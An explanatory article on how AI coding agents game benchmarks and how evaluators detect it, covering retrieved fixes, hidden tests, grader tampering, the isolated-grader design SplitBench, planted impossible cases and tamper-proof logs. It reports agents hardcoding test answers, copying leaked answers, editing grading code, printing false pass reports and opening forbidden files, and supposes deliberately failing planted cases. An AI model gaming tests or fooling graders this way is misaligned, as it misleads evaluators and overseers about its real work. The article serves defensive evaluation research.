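Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73 per cent once it could no longer look up fixes, a smaller drop than the audit might suggest. If 63 per cent of its original successes relied on a retrieved fix, it solved only about 32 per cent of the tasks without one (37 per cent of 87.1). It must therefore have been able to fix most of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up, so counting the attempts that cheated overstates how much cheating raised the score.

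Leaks can still change which model appears better. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 at its Max setting by 2.8 points with ordinary access but trailed it by 4.5 points under the stricter rules.

Restricting internet access could also block documentation that a programmer would legitimately consult, so missing answers may not fully explain the drops. Jain adds that the size of the drops depends on the instructions. Models tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later fixes from the version histories in its test environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

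### Hidden tests for code

Tests that an agent can run while it works resemble the public part of a Kaggle leaderboard. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, each with a folder of tests that the agent could run, read and edit. It therefore held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

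A program with hardcoded answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. On 145 ordinary problems, Codex hardcoded answers once and Claude Code three times (0.7 and 2.1 per cent). On nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of many correct answers, Codex did so four times and Claude Code three times. Both agents were much more likely to hardcode answers when an honest solution might not pass. They ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates may not apply to current models.

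The hidden tests were a disappointing way to detect cheating. They flagged some legitimate programs that were too slow or mishandled an unusual case. They also missed three Claude Code programs that relied on a rule of thumb, because the same rule happened to work on the hidden tests. An LLM judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection very little.

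Gabor and colleagues drew their hidden tests from the same pool as the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether it can join two tables and whether it can group the results, and a hidden test would check both in one query. The 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel.

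All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings widened it.

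Zhao and colleagues treat the entire gap as gaming, because the written specification requires every combination that they test. But honest mistakes can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The program passes 95 per cent of tests that use one feature, but only about 81 per cent of tests that need four (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points without any gaming. The SpecBench gap is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate how well a program works, but weaker evidence that gaming is the cause.

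Hidden tests are also useful when the agents' task is to design a test. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a cheap test that would reproduce models' scores on established benchmarks. Of the eight agents whose tests ran to completion, the agent whose test best matched the benchmarks it could see ranked fourth on the hidden ones.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

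An agent may also be able to edit the grader. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested defences against this and against agents reading the test data. Using only one defence left the other attack possible. With both in place, all of their scripted attacks failed.

In a further experiment, two kinds of agent, built on small language models, tried to improve a score without being told to cheat. The agents tried to change the grading code in half of the runs. Protecting the code stopped these edits from affecting the score, but raised the typical running time by 25 to 31 per cent. The rate of attempts is hard to interpret, because any edit to the grading code counted, even a clumsy one. The two kinds of agent also had equal numbers of runs, so the overall rate could mean that one kind tried in every run and the other in none.

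Locking the grading code doesn't fully protect it, because grading a program usually means running it. Once the agent's program is running, it can interfere with the tests around it or print a false report that they all passed. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with a system called SplitBench, which works in four steps:

1. It copies the agent's files into a fresh environment.
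2. It sends the test inputs there without the expected outputs.
3. It runs the agent's program and collects whatever comes back.
4. A separate grader outside that environment compares the results with the expected outputs.

In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The environment that runs the program receives the expression but not the expected answer. A separate grader checks only the returned value, so a false report that the test passed has no effect.

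Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, typically for about $10 each. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7 per cent of 1,374 attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 scripted attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is less impressive because the researchers included a converted task only if it rejected all the attacks written for it.

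In a better test, an agent running Opus 5.5 tried to pass without solving the task. In some attempts, it had only a description of SplitBench. In others, it could also read the grading code, but not the expected answers.

| Outcome | Description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed for other reasons | 8 | 9 |

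SplitBench thus rejected 84 per cent of completed attempts in the first condition and 75 per cent in the second. None of the passes came from a flaw in SplitBench. In one task with a weak test, the agent had to count the tokens (words or parts of words) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had weaknesses like this, and moving the grader doesn't fix them.

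The researchers also attacked the original graders and submitted the resulting files to SplitBench. Of 71 false passes, SplitBench rejected 55. The other 16 passed both because of weak tests or answers already public. The attacking model's safeguards interfered with most of the attempts on the original graders, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

### Cases that no honest agent can pass

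Wahi discovered the copied answers by accident. The answer key for one of the 47 contract cases wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet the agents with a perfect score had given it.

That accident gave Wahi the idea for the impossible cases now planted in the test suite. They take almost no effort to add, and they can reveal that answers have leaked even if nobody knows how. An evaluator deciding which files to hide, by contrast, has to foresee how answers could leak.

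Planted cases work best against an agent that copies everything. If an agent copies a random 30 per cent of its answers, one planted case has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and five have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵). An agent that looks up answers only for cases it finds difficult may be more likely to copy the planted ones. But an agent that can recognise planted cases can fail them on purpose, though Wahi hasn't observed this.

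They also can't detect every kind of gaming. The agent that tuned its thresholds with 128 calls never saw an expected answer, so it had nothing to copy.

NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic changed the tests in common coding benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. As with the ambiguous problems in *EVILGENIE*, these rates may be higher than in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually passes.

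### Telling agents what counts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling an agent that a hidden test exists. Codex stopped memorising after the researchers told it about the hidden test, but they had also changed three other things. Zhao and colleagues told agents in the specifications that people would use the features together, but the agents still wrote programs that failed when features had to work together.

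The evidence about restating a rule is clearer. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) asked three Claude models to replace a leaked password-like key throughout a software project without opening a file that held other services' secrets. They opened the file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually by searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, which meant opening every file.

Ghosh then added a paragraph to the part of the instructions about final checks. It listed the files that the agent could search and explained that filtering a search's output didn't make the search acceptable. None of 24 attempts with this paragraph broke the rule. Some agents had apparently understood "don't open" as "don't display", so part of what looked like disobedience was a misunderstanding. The experiment covers only one task and can't separate the effect of the paragraph's wording from that of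 its position.

Writing a clearer instruction takes much less work than building a new grader. But it mainly helps with agents that would follow it, so an evaluator still needs some way to detect the others.

### Opus 5.5 on hardened tasks

Ghosh detects rule-breaking with a tamper-proof record of what the agent does. A program the agent can't reach signs each command, each network request and each opening of a forbidden file. The grader uses this record and the final state of the system, and ignores the agent's own account. In the key-replacement task, an agent that opened the forbidden file got no credit, even if everything else was right.

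Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions get full marks and scripted cheats get zero. The released tasks come with 40 different cheats. These checks have found flaws in the grading. For example, one cheat that disguised a secret by writing it backwards got full marks until Ghosh fixed the grader.

Opus 5.5 then made 127 attempts at eight hardened tasks and never took a shortcut that the grader rewarded. This is encouraging, especially since Ghosh's checks covered how the agent did the work as well as the result. However, only one of the tasks is public, and it accounts for 16 of the attempts.

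If all the attempts were independent and equally risky, zero in 127 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. In training, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 200 rewarded shortcuts over 200,000 scored attempts, roughly the number in the last part of DeepSeek-R1's training, and each reward would make similar shortcuts more likely. Ghosh acknowledges that a model trained against these graders might find holes that Opus 5.5 didn't find in ordinary use.
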